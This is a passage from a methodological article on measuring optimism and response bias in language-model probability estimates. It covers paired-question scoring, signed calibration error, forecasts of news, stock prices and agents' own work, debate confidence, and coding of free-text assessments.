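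Jev's answers added up to 5.4 points too much. Li and colleagues interpret a positive sum as too much probability for "yes", which is a form of response bias. For Qwen3.8-27B, the result depended on how they obtained the number. When they asked the model to write down a probability, its answers also added up to 5.4 points too much. When they instead used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its reply, the answers fell 26.4 points short. OptimismBench's interpretation would make the same model both mildly optimistic and severely pessimistic about whether sentences follow from each other. All the OptimismBench scores come from written numbers, so this particular reversal can't explain the differences between its models, but it shows how far the sum can be off when optimism plays no part.

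Models can also lean strongly towards one outcome while their answers add up to almost exactly 100. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026), Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills asked GPT-5 how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win various states in the 2020 US election. GPT-5 answered as 553 different people, matched to participants in an earlier study. The sum of the two chances for a state differed from 100 by 0.004 points on average, compared with 24.8 points for the human participants. Yet GPT-5 rated Trump 82 points more likely than Biden to win Missouri, and Biden 39 points more likely to win Michigan. A Trump supporter would consider the Missouri estimate very hopeful and a Biden supporter would consider it very gloomy, but the estimate's Skew is practically zero for both.

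GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers in that experiment, which probably helped it make the totals match. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) reports a similar effect in Google's Gemma, which gave almost perfectly matching estimates for dice rolls when it saw both questions in one prompt and could reason before answering. Detecting response bias therefore requires separate questions, as in OptimismBench, because a model that has seen both may get a low Skew just by subtracting one answer from 100%.

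*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a stricter version of the same test, drawn from economics. It treats a model's probabilities as betting prices and calculates how much a gambler could win for certain. Suppose a model gives a bakery a 70% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of closing. A gambler could sell the model a bet on each outcome, for $70 and $50, and each bet would pay $100 if it won. The gambler collects $120, pays out $100 whatever happens and keeps $20, the same figure as the model's Skew. If the answers add up to less than 100, the gambler buys both bets instead.

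Andrews and Sarkar stress that a coherent forecaster, one who leaves no room for such a profit, may still be badly wrong. Their example is someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, who is absurdly optimistic but perfectly coherent. Still, coherence seems to be related to accuracy. Among the 15 models they tested on stock returns, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. So a Skew far from zero, in either direction, is a reason to be careful with a model's estimates, but the user can't tell from it which way to correct them.

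### Rescoring six models

The answers that Cho and Koshiyama collected can still be used to compare optimism if the two are subtracted instead of added:

half-difference = (success − failure) / 2 = p + θ − 50

Response bias now cancels, and the gap between two models' half-differences is the gap between their tilts.

Cho and Koshiyama published six models' average answers to the two questions, as distances from 50. The half-differences in the table are calculated from those figures and do not appear in their paper. The models are listed in order of half-difference. Small mismatches between the published columns come from rounding.

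| Model | Success minus 50 | Failure minus 50 | Skew | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | +3.8 | +1.2 | +5.0 | +1.30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +7.3 | +5.8 | +13.1 | +0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 | +9.7 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6.6 | −1.1 | −7.7 | −2.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.2 | +6.4 | +6.1 | −3.30 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | −1.9 | +5.6 | +3.8 | −3.75 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet 4.6 are 20.8 points apart on Skew but only 3.5 points apart on the half-difference. Their answers about success differ by 13.9 points (57.3 versus 43.4). By the formulas, 3.5 points of that gap come from tilt and 10.4 from response bias. With response bias removed, all six models' average estimates of the chance of success fall between 46% and 51%.

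The half-difference also ranks the models in a different order from Skew. Sonnet 4.6 is the only one of the six with a negative Skew, but Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which are optimistic by Skew, have slightly lower half-differences. Those two models put the chance of success a little below 50% and the chance of failure at about 56%. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as moderate optimism, but they also sort models by whether each average is above or below 50, and under that scheme a low figure for success with a high one for failure counts as pessimism. Classical optimism requires the opposite pattern, which none of the six models shows.

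Rescoring also affects the claim that smaller models tend to be more optimistic than larger ones from the same company. On Skew, the gap between the small and the large model in this table is 13.8 points for Anthropic, 3.4 for OpenAI and 1.2 for Google. On the half-difference, the gap is about 5 points for Google and 1.4 for OpenAI, and Anthropic's smaller model is about half a point less optimistic than its larger one.

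These gaps are small enough that details of the method could produce them. The published averages come from a pilot with five runs per question. The paper also gives a second set of figures for GPT-5.4-mini, +6.7 and +6.4. These figures add up to the same Skew of 13.1, but the half-difference falls from 0.75 to 0.15 and the gap to Sonnet 4.6 from 3.5 to 2.9. The number of scenarios also limits the precision. If the difference between two models varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of ten points, the average over 60 scenarios has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet 4.6 might then be real, but the order of the bottom three models could not be distinguished from chance.

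Cho and Koshiyama also leave out every answer of exactly 50, which they treat as a refusal. These made up 2% to 30% of answers, depending on the model. But in scenarios designed to be ambiguous, 50 may be an honest estimate. Cho and Koshiyama report that including these answers would change Skew by at most 1.3 points and would not reverse its sign for any model. The effect on the half-difference could be larger. Suppose a model answers 60 for success and 40 for failure in 70% of its runs, and 50 to both questions in the rest. Its half-difference is 7 when all the answers count and 10 when the 50s are left out, so the exclusion exaggerates the lean of models that often answer 50.

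A pull towards the middle of the scale has the opposite effect. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four older models about future weather and political events, and found errors that fit a theory of human judgment in which every estimate moves part of the way towards 50%. If so, a model whose underlying estimate of success is 40% might answer 44 for success and 56 for failure. The answers still add up to 100, so Skew is zero, but the half-difference shrinks from −10 to −6. The averages in OptimismBench are close to 50, so the effect there should be small. With an average chance of 47%, the same pull would move the half-difference by 1.2 points.

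The effect of the word "not" is harder to rule out. OptimismBench mostly asks whether something good will happen and then whether it will not, so a model that treats negated statements differently can seem to have a tilt. The results of Li and colleagues, whose questions had no good or bad answer, suggest how large this effect could be. Jev overrated plain statements by 4.7 points and negated ones by 0.7. Qwen3.8-27B, when it wrote its probabilities down, overrated plain statements by 0.9 points and negated ones by 4.6. If the plain statements had described good outcomes, Jev would have seemed to have a tilt of +2.0 and Qwen3.8-27B one of −1.85. That gap of almost four points is slightly larger than the one between GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet 4.6. Some of it may come from a pull towards 50%, because the plain statements were true only a third of the time, but that pull isn't optimism either.

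### Opportunities, risks and recommendations

In a smaller pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama applied the Skew formula to two other kinds of rating. For recommendations, a model rates from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend a course of action and, separately, the alternative. For what they call salience, it separately rates how significant the opportunities and the risks in a scenario are. All seven models scored as optimistic on salience (about +16 to +42), but six scored as cautious on recommendations (about −13 to −70).

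Both results may follow from adding the ratings together. The average of a model's two ratings is 50 plus half its Skew, and the table shows this average for four of the models.

| Model | Skew, recommendations | Average rating | Skew, salience | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −69.6 | 15 | +36.6 | 68 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −60.3 | 20 | +42.3 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | −37.4 | 31 | +21.1 | 61 |
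| Mistral Large | +5.5 | 53 | +35.3 | 68 |

A cautious adviser who rates the action 20 and the alternative 80 gets a Skew of zero, and so does a bold one who rates them 80 and 20. Llama's score of −69.6 means it gave low ratings to both options. Those ratings may be reasonable, because the options are not exact opposites. In one scenario, a city council can approve a bike lane proposal in its current form or put it aside for further study. A model could sensibly recommend neither and instead suggest approving the proposal with a few changes.

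Ratings of opportunities and risks have even less reason to add up to 100, since an ambitious plan can have plenty of both. A model that rates the opportunities at 60 and the risks at 80 scores +40, even though it rates the risks higher. The positive scores therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that models consider opportunities more significant than risks. They may only show that models rate most things as significant when asked. However, the salience prompt in the appendix asks for a list of three factors, each marked as positive, negative or neutral, instead of two ratings. If the scores came from that prompt, this explanation may not apply.

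Cho and Koshiyama argue from the change of sign between the two kinds of rating that models have no single lean that carries over to every task. That could well be true, but adding the two ratings can't show it. Subtracting one from the other would be a better test, because it would show whether a model that favours action also gives more attention to opportunities.

Independent evidence shows that advice does not simply follow from a probability estimate. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal matters, stating the same odds either as a chance of success, such as 60%, or as a chance of not succeeding, such as 40%. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.6% of cases switched between yes and no, and the most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the wording emphasised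 failure. The models did not have to estimate the odds, so a researcher who infers optimism from recommendations could mistake a reaction to wording for a difference in expectations.

### What paired questions can still measure

Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge much of this. They define Skew as a measure of internal consistency, say that very different patterns of answers can produce the same score, and publish the two averages needed for the rescoring. But the formulas imply that Skew measures the joint inflation they recognise in GPT-5.4-mini, or its reverse, in every model, so the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" in their main results are misleading. Their comparisons across languages, and between base models and their post-trained versions, have the same limitation because they also rely on Skew.

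The design is useful because researchers can estimate both response bias and relative tilt from the same answers. Response bias is worth measuring in its own right because it can change the number a user gets by several points. It also depends on the form of the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that rephrasing questions to call for a yes or no changed models' answers in English, German and Polish.

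Forecasters can combine the two answers into a single estimate. For the start-up in the abstract, the answer about success gives a 70% chance of success and the answer about failure implies 85%, for an average of 77.5%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a similar rule that averages the odds on a logarithmic scale. This rule gives about 78% here and works better for probabilities close to 0 or 100%, where a few percentage points change the odds a lot.

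Two changes to the 60 scenarios would make them a better test of relative optimism. Half could describe the good outcome with a "not", as in a patient who does not relapse, so that any effect of negation would cancel out across the set. The set could also include equal numbers of plans that are likely and unlikely to succeed, to balance the pull towards the middle. Researchers who have the individual answers could then rescore the remaining ten models, including Opus 4.6, the other model that Skew classes as pessimistic.

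## Comparing estimates with what happened

Half-differences can rank models by optimism, but only events with known outcomes can show whether any of the models is too hopeful.

### Why calibration scores miss optimism

Researchers who know the outcomes usually check a model's calibration, meaning whether the events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A common score, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N forecasts into groups of similar probability. If group k contains nₖ forecasts that average fₖ percent, and oₖ percent of its events occurred, then

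ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |fₖ − oₖ|

The absolute value bars remove the sign of each gap. The other standard score, the Brier score, also loses the sign because it averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0).

ECE and the Brier score don't show whether forecasts are too hopeful or too gloomy. If 60 of 100 start-ups survive, a forecaster who gave each a 70% chance was ten points too hopeful, and one who gave each 50% was ten points too gloomy, but both have an ECE of 10 points and a Brier score of 0.25. A finding of overconfidence doesn't establish the direction of the error either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Their forecasts may have been too close to 100% on some questions and too close to 0% on others.

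Signed error is the average forecast minus the rate at which the events occurred, so it shows whether forecasts were too high or too low on average. It is +10 for the first forecaster and −10 for the second. In the start-up example, the sign is enough to tell the hopeful forecaster from the gloomy one, because survival is a good outcome. It isn't enough when the questions cover both good and bad events, because a model that overestimates the chance of wars also has a positive signed error.

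### Splitting the error by good and bad events

The remedy is to calculate the signed error separately for good and bad events. Call the two results G and B. In terms of valence tilt θ and response bias b,

G = θ + b

B = −θ + b

so θ = (G − B) / 2 and b = (G + B) / 2. The table works through an invented example.

| Events | Average forecast | Occurred | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | 50% | +12 |
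| Bad | 44% | 40% | +4 |

The tilt is (12 − 4) / 2 = +4 points and the response bias is (12 + 4) / 2 = +8. This model is somewhat optimistic, but its tendency to give high numbers is twice as large as its optimism. If the set contains equal numbers of good and bad events, the signed error for the whole set is +8, which is the response bias alone.

The good and bad events don't have to be opposites, as they do in paired questions. The good ones could be product launches and the bad ones strikes, so the questions don't need the word "not". But the two kinds should happen about equally often. If the good events are rarer, a model that pulls its estimates towards the middle of the scale will look optimistic. Someone also has to decide which events are good, preferably before seeing the forecasts, and leave out events that people disagree about, such as one party winning an election.

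Luck is a bigger obstacle. The standard error of a rate r measured over n events is √(r(1 − r) / n). With 100 events of each kind, that is 5.0 points for the good events in the example and 4.9 for the bad ones. The standard error of the tilt is then

½ × √(5.0² + 4.9²) = 3.5 points

The tilt of +4 has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +11, so the model might not be optimistic at all. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 1,200 events of each kind, and more if the events are connected. A hundred start-ups that go through the same recession provide much less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

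Most of this uncertainty disappears from a comparison of two models that forecast the same events. Both are compared with the same outcomes, so luck shifts both tilts equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the gap between the two forecasts. If that gap has a standard deviation of ten points across events, the standard error of the difference in tilt is only 0.7 points, compared with about 5 if each model had its own set of events. A few hundred events can therefore be enough to show that one model is more optimistic than another, even when it would take many more to show that either is too optimistic.

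### Forecasts of news events

In early studies, models leaned towards "yes". In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus to twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The questions were still open, so no model could have known the answers. The forecasts averaged 57.35%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened, a signed error of about +12 points. Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that this was a form of yes-saying. But the error could be mostly luck, because the 1,007 forecasts shared only 31 outcomes, which gives the event rate a standard error of about 9 points.

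A larger study makes luck an unlikely explanation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The signed error was +14.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, +11.8 for GPT-4o and +7.1 for Claude Sonnet, with a standard error of roughly two points.

Neither study sorted its questions by whether "yes" would be good news, so these errors can't be split into tilt (θ) and response bias (b). If a fraction g of the events are good, the signed error for the whole set is b + (2g − 1)θ. GPT-4o's +11.8 could be all response bias. It could also be all tilt, but if 80% of the questions were about good events, the tilt would have to be nearly 20 points. In Spiro's breakdown by topic, the models' average error was positive in all five categories, including geopolitics (+7.4) and health (+12.1), where many questions are probably about conflicts and outbreaks.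 A model with only an optimistic tilt would underestimate the chance of those. This suggests that response bias accounts for a good part of the error, but only sorting the individual questions could confirm it.

The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro interprets as a sign that they behave almost like a single forecaster. Part of that correlation is automatic, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If two models gave unrelated random forecasts, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would correlate at 0.86 on events that happen half the time. The correlation does confirm that shared luck cancels when models are compared on the same questions. At 0.77, the standard error of the difference between two models is about half what it would be on separate sets of questions.

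### Forecasts of share prices and experiments

Share prices come closer to a test of optimism, since most investors want them to rise. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools for looking up past prices and news, and asked them to predict the returns of large US companies over periods from one day to about six months. GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted a gain in 69–70% of the 396 tasks, but the price rose in 51%.

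The gap of 18 or 19 points compares the number of predicted gains with the number of actual gains. It doesn't use probabilities, so it is not a signed error. If every share had a 54% chance of rising, even a perfect forecaster who had to name the likelier direction would say "up" every time. However, Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which the evidence available at the time supported the later price movement, so the models should have been able to foresee many of the falls. Claude Fable 5 got the direction right in 79.4% of tasks. Combined with the numbers of predicted and actual gains, this implies that it correctly predicted nearly all the rises but mistook about 40% of the falls for rises.

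The models' predictions lean strongly towards gains, but this may reflect a tendency to give positive numbers rather than optimism. Researchers could check by asking for the return of a short seller, who profits when a share falls. A model that tends to give positive numbers would predict gains for the short seller too often as well. Subtracting the average actual return from the average predicted return would also be more informative than counting gains, particularly because the models' predictions were typically less than half the size of the actual moves.

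Recommendations to buy are weaker evidence of optimism. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed companies, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models gave a buy or sell call on the same stock, they all said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market fell. Buying a share that has a 55% chance of rising can be sensible, so these calls don't show that the models overestimated the odds. Zhang also left out "hold" answers, which a model may give instead of "sell" when a stock's prospects look doubtful. The differences between the models are more striking. DeepSeek said "sell" in 27.5% of its calls, compared with 1.8% for Claude.

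*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) has data that would allow a clearer test. It had five recent models predict how much each of 288 ideas would change the result of a training run, then compared the predictions with the actual results. The best model's predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49). Like a calibration score, R² doesn't show whether predictions were too high or too low, but subtracting the average actual improvement from the average predicted improvement would show whether the models expected too much.

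*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a similar test with 200–500 completed clinical trials. A model would be given only what was known when each trial began and would estimate its chance of success. The paper predicts overestimates, because journals prefer to publish positive results and models learn from journals. One of the proposed measures uses only the forecasts for trials that failed. Any forecast above zero is too high for those trials, so every forecaster who gives one will look optimistic. The measure therefore has to include the trials that succeeded as well.

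### When models already know the answer

A model tested on past events may have read about the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the Metaculus questions as probably leaked, because all three models were more than 95% sure of the right answer. Some of these questions may have been easy instead. Either way, the error on them is close to zero, which lowers the average. GPT-4o's signed error across all the questions is 11.8 points. If its error on the flagged questions were exactly zero, its error on the rest would be about 16 points.

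Leakage shrinks tilt and response bias in the same way, so it usually makes a model look less biased than it is. It also distorts comparisons between models, since a newer model is likely to have seen more of the answers. In some cases it could look like optimism. Suppose half of a set of projects succeeded, and a model remembers half of the successes from the news but none of the failures. If it gives the remembered projects a 100% chance of success and all the others 50%, its forecasts average 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high.

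*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several less obvious leaks. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model answering in 2025 can infer "no" from the fact that the question has been settled, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search tools limited to older pages can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched pages from before December 2018 for "wuhan", the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became internationally known only during the pandemic.

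The choice of questions can affect signed error even without a leak. Researchers often write questions from news reports, and news mostly covers things that happened. If this raises the share of "yes" outcomes from 45% to 60% and a model's forecasts stay the same, its signed error falls by 15 points. A model that overestimates the probability of most events might then look well calibrated or even pessimistic.

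The safest method is to collect forecasts before the events happen, as Schoenegger and colleagues did. The next best is to use only events from after the model's release. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, a benchmark built from market questions settled after the models' training. A stated training cutoff is less reliable than a release date, because models sometimes seem to know about events after their cutoff. In the share-price study, the test period began just after the release of the oldest model, but the others came out later and could have been trained on some of the prices. The three leading models' scores fell by about 15 to 45 points from the first test period to the last, while the score of a simple rule based on recent price trends stayed about the same. Leakage would produce that pattern, and if it is the cause, the models may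 lean even more towards predicting gains when they don't know the answer.

### Market prices as a yardstick

Researchers can compare a model's estimates with prediction market prices instead of waiting for outcomes. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. A price is also less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome. But researchers who make this comparison assume that the market is unbiased.

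In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared prices with outcomes on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. They studied 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets ended in "yes", a signed error of +4.4 points. The error was +0.9 points in a comparison group of markets about outside events. Most of the overpricing came from traders other than the person who asked the question, and it appeared even when that person never traded.

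Chen and colleagues also looked separately at markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, and found that these were not overpriced. If the error is +4.4 points for wanted outcomes and zero for unwanted ones, the formulas give a tilt and a response bias of about 2.2 points each. So half of this pattern, which looks like pure optimism, could be due to a general lean towards "yes".

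A language model that copied these prices would overestimate people's success by 4.4 points but appear unbiased compared with the market, while a model with accurate odds would appear pessimistic. Copying is possible because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, models may have read human forecasts in their training data or found them through search. Other markets have different distortions. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares Kalshi with another large market, Polymarket, describes as a central regularity that bettors overprice long shots and underprice favourites. Compared with such prices, an accurate model would seem too pessimistic about ambitious plans.

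### Agents' estimates of their own work

Researchers can also ask a model working as an agent, which carries out a task over many steps, to estimate what the task will take, and then measure what it took. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They recorded each run without limiting the model's resources, then showed the model its own run up to a certain step and asked it either to estimate, as a range, how much more it would need to finish or to say that finishing was impossible. The resource was the model's own computation in the first three settings, and money, time and storage space in the warehouse.

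In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were too low more often than too high. Models were also slow to recognise failure. When 60% of the budget was gone, they still judged success achievable in more than 70% of the runs that eventually failed. Lin and colleagues call this a general optimistic bias. Some of it may arise because a run can't use less than nothing but can use far more than expected, so a range centred on typical use will tend to be too low. The figure for failed runs also leaves out the runs where a prediction of success was right, so even well-calibrated predictions could look optimistic.

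Estimates of time mostly err in the other direction. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a piece of code, and then timed the models. The paper's headline figure, an overestimate by a factor of four to seven, describes only the two OpenAI models. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer models on 222 tasks, many of them much longer, and compared each forecast with a separate run that had no time limit.

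| Model | Study | Typical estimate divided by actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Garikaparthi | 6.11 |
| GPT-4o | Garikaparthi | 3.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | Garikaparthi | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | Garikaparthi | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | 1.3 |

The first four figures are medians. The last three are geometric means, which average ratios so that a forecast of twice the actual time and a forecast of half the actual time cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Fable 5.1's for 63%. People, by contrast, usually expect to finish sooner than they do, a mistake known as the planning fallacy.

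If finishing sooner and spending less are both good outcomes, models' estimates are too optimistic about budgets and mostly too pessimistic about time. The budget test and AgentTime, each run alone, would therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether models are optimists. More likely, each task has its own source of error. Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed. That would produce long estimates whatever the model's general outlook.

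A signed error on one task therefore combines any general bias toward optimism or pessimism with an error specific to that task, and more data from the same task can't separate the two. The opposite signs don't rule out a general trait, since one model could be consistently more optimistic than the others about both time and money. To find out, researchers would need to test the same models on many kinds of task, and these three studies have no model in common.

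### Confidence in winning a debate

One side of a debate wins and the other loses, so debaters' chances of winning must average 50%, and no one has to judge the debate to know this. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's arguments, and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more. Human college debaters in an earlier study gave an average estimate of 65%.

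The bias shrank but did not disappear when models debated copies of themselves. In these debates, their average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%.

This is overconfidence, because the models overrate their own performance. Expecting things to turn out well in general gives no reason to favour either side, since one side's win is the other's loss. The budget estimates in BAGEN may also partly reflect overconfidence, because they too concern the model's own work, and Lin and colleagues found that weaker models underestimated more. Post-training may contribute to this kind of overconfidence.

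Two additions to the debates would show where the extra 23 points at the start come from. Models could also state their chance of losing, which would reveal any general tendency to give high numbers. A copy of the model that isn't debating could estimate each side's chance of winning from the same speeches. If its estimates averaged 50% while the debaters' averaged 73%, the difference would come from taking part in the debate rather than from a hopeful view of how things turn out.

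## Measuring optimism in free-text assessments

People who ask a chatbot about a plan usually get several paragraphs rather than a percentage. The model has to choose which risks to raise, how likely and how serious to call each one, whether to recommend going ahead, and what tone to use. Optimism could affect any of these choices, but so could other things. Longer replies tend to raise more risks, and a polite model may praise a plan it would rate as likely to fail.

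Researchers then have to turn the text into scores. They often use another language model, called a judge, which can make mistakes of its own.

### Scoring the forecast apart from the tone

Text is usually scored with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive the wording is. Assessments of plans tend to mix praise with criticism, and Messerschmidt (2026) notes that even mature sentiment tools struggle with reviews that do this. Sentiment is also the wrong thing to measure. In the story-writing test for the Core Sentiment Inventory, for example, the judge rated how tragic each story was, but a story can be tragic without making a forecast.

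The scheme below gives each assessment six scores. The percentages attached to words are only examples.

| Score | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Risks raised | The number of different things that could go wrong |
| Likelihood of each risk | The chance that it happens: 40% for "may", "might" or "could", 70% for "probably" |
| Seriousness of each risk | The chance that the plan fails if it happens: 10% for a nuisance, 30% for real harm, 80% for "most likely fatal" |
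| Forecast | The overall chance of success that the text gives |
| Verdict | +1 for going ahead, −1 for not going ahead, 0 for a mixed or missing recommendation |
| Tone | From −2 (cold) to +2 (enthusiastic) |

A separate coder should score tone from a copy with the forecast and verdict blanked out, because a low forecast may make the whole text seem cold to the coder.

Here are two invented assessments of the same bakery. The first is warm:

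> What a lovely idea! Your sourdough already has fans, and the spot by the station is charming. I'm worried about the lease. The landlord will probably raise the rent next year, and that would most likely be fatal. A chain might also open nearby and do real harm to sales. I'd put your chance of still trading in three years at 30%, so I hope you won't sign yet. I'm rooting for you!

The second is cool:

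> The plan is thin. The landlord may raise the rent, which would be a nuisance. Staff will probably leave in the first year, and replacing them would be a nuisance too. The oven could break down and need a minor repair. A chain might open nearby, but it would have little effect on regular customers. The business has a 75% chance of still trading in three years. I recommend signing the lease.

Multiplying a risk's likelihood by its seriousness gives the chance that it sinks the plan. If q is the likelihood and s the seriousness, and the risks are independent, the risks together imply

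chance of success = (1 − q₁s₁) × (1 − q₂s₂) × …

| Score | Warm assessment | Cool assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Risks raised | 2 | 4 |
| Rent rise | 70% × 80% = 56% | 40% × 10% = 4% |
| Rival chain | 40% × 30% = 12% | 40% × 10% = 4% |
| Staff leaving | not raised | 70% × 10% = 7% |
| Broken oven | not raised | 40% × 10% = 4% |
| Chance of success implied by the risks | 39% | 82% |
| Forecast | 30% | 75% |
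| Verdict | −1 | +1 |
| Tone | +2 | −1 |

A sentiment score or a count of the risks would rank the warm assessment as more optimistic, even though its forecast is 45 points lower than the other assessment's.

Both forecasts are somewhat below the figure implied by the risks, which makes sense if the writer allowed for problems that the text doesn't mention. Many real assessments give no overall number, and the implied figure is then the best substitute. Researchers can test how well it works by comparing the two figures in assessments that do give an overall number.

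Of the scores, the forecast measures optimism most directly. The verdict also depends on what the owner can afford to lose, since a 30% chance may be worth taking with spare cash but not with a mortgage. Likelihood scores can be hard to compare across models, because one model may write "probably" for a 60% chance and another for an 80% chance. A researcher can reduce this problem by separately asking each model to give a percentage for the phrase in that sentence.

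The wording of a request can also affect a free-text assessment. A model may write a different assessment when asked about a plan's chance of success than when asked about its risk of failure. Researchers can make both requests in separate conversations, code the chance of success and the chance of failure from the two replies, and calculate the half-difference as they would for paired questions.

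### Position, word and verdict

The most thoroughly tested method for reading decisions from text comes from research on moral judgment. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google twenty moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying. Each dilemma offers a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following the rule. Huang collected 1.35 million answers from 23 configurations of these models, which differed mainly in how much the model could reason before answering.

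A model that answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an action may disapprove of the action, but it may also be biased toward the word "no" or toward the last option listed. Huang separated these explanations with crossed question forms, asking the question in every combination of wording and order. Changing "approve" to "oppose" reverses which answer supports the action, and printing "no" before "yes" swaps their positions.

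For each order, Huang calculated how much more often the model supported the action when "yes" was the supporting answer than when "no" was. Call this difference D. It runs from −1 to +1, and a model that ignores the form of the question has a D of zero. Then

word effect = (D with "yes" first + D with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (D with "yes" first − D with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, D was −0.91 with "yes" first and about −0.48 with "no" first, the latter calculated from Huang's published effects. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so the model was strongly biased towards the word "no" and slightly biased towards the last option. The estimates exclude answers that didn't follow the required format, which this model often gave when "no" came first.

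These forms can't separate the word "yes" from affirming what the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced the two words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer. Any remaining pull towards affirming is the verdict effect. It was close to zero in Sonnet 4.5 (+0.04) but +0.42 in OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning. A model with an effect that large would affirm 71% of the time on a dilemma where it had no preference. Luna scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, which compares "approve" with "oppose" but keeps "yes" first, so it would have appeared nearly unbiased.

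The size of the verdict effect depends on how the researcher reverses the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of changing one verb, Luna's effect fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The same crossing would work for forecasts, with "Is the bakery likely to survive?" and "Is the bakery likely to close?" in place of "approve" and "oppose". A model with a strong verdict effect would tend to answer yes to both.

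### Transcribing written decisions

Huang's other approach removed the answer options. The models read a dilemma and the two possible courses of action, then wrote in their own words what they would do. A judge's task was to record which course the text chose, or that it made no clear commitment, without considering whether the decision was right.

Two judges, one from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI's GPT family, read 23,035 responses from 21 of the configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 cases that both scored. In the other 159, one judge recorded a choice and the other recorded none. Huang changed the order of the options in the judges' instructions, replaced the labels with neutral ones and repeated the judgments. None of these checks switched a decision from one course to the other.

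Huang then coded 120 responses, chosen because they were hard, without seeing the judges' labels. Huang's labels matched the Claude judge's on 88% of the responses and the GPT judge's on 78%. Almost all the disagreements were again about commitment. When Huang and a judge both labeled a response as making a clear choice, they disagreed on which choice it made in none of 91 cases for the Claude judge and one of 83 for the GPT judge.

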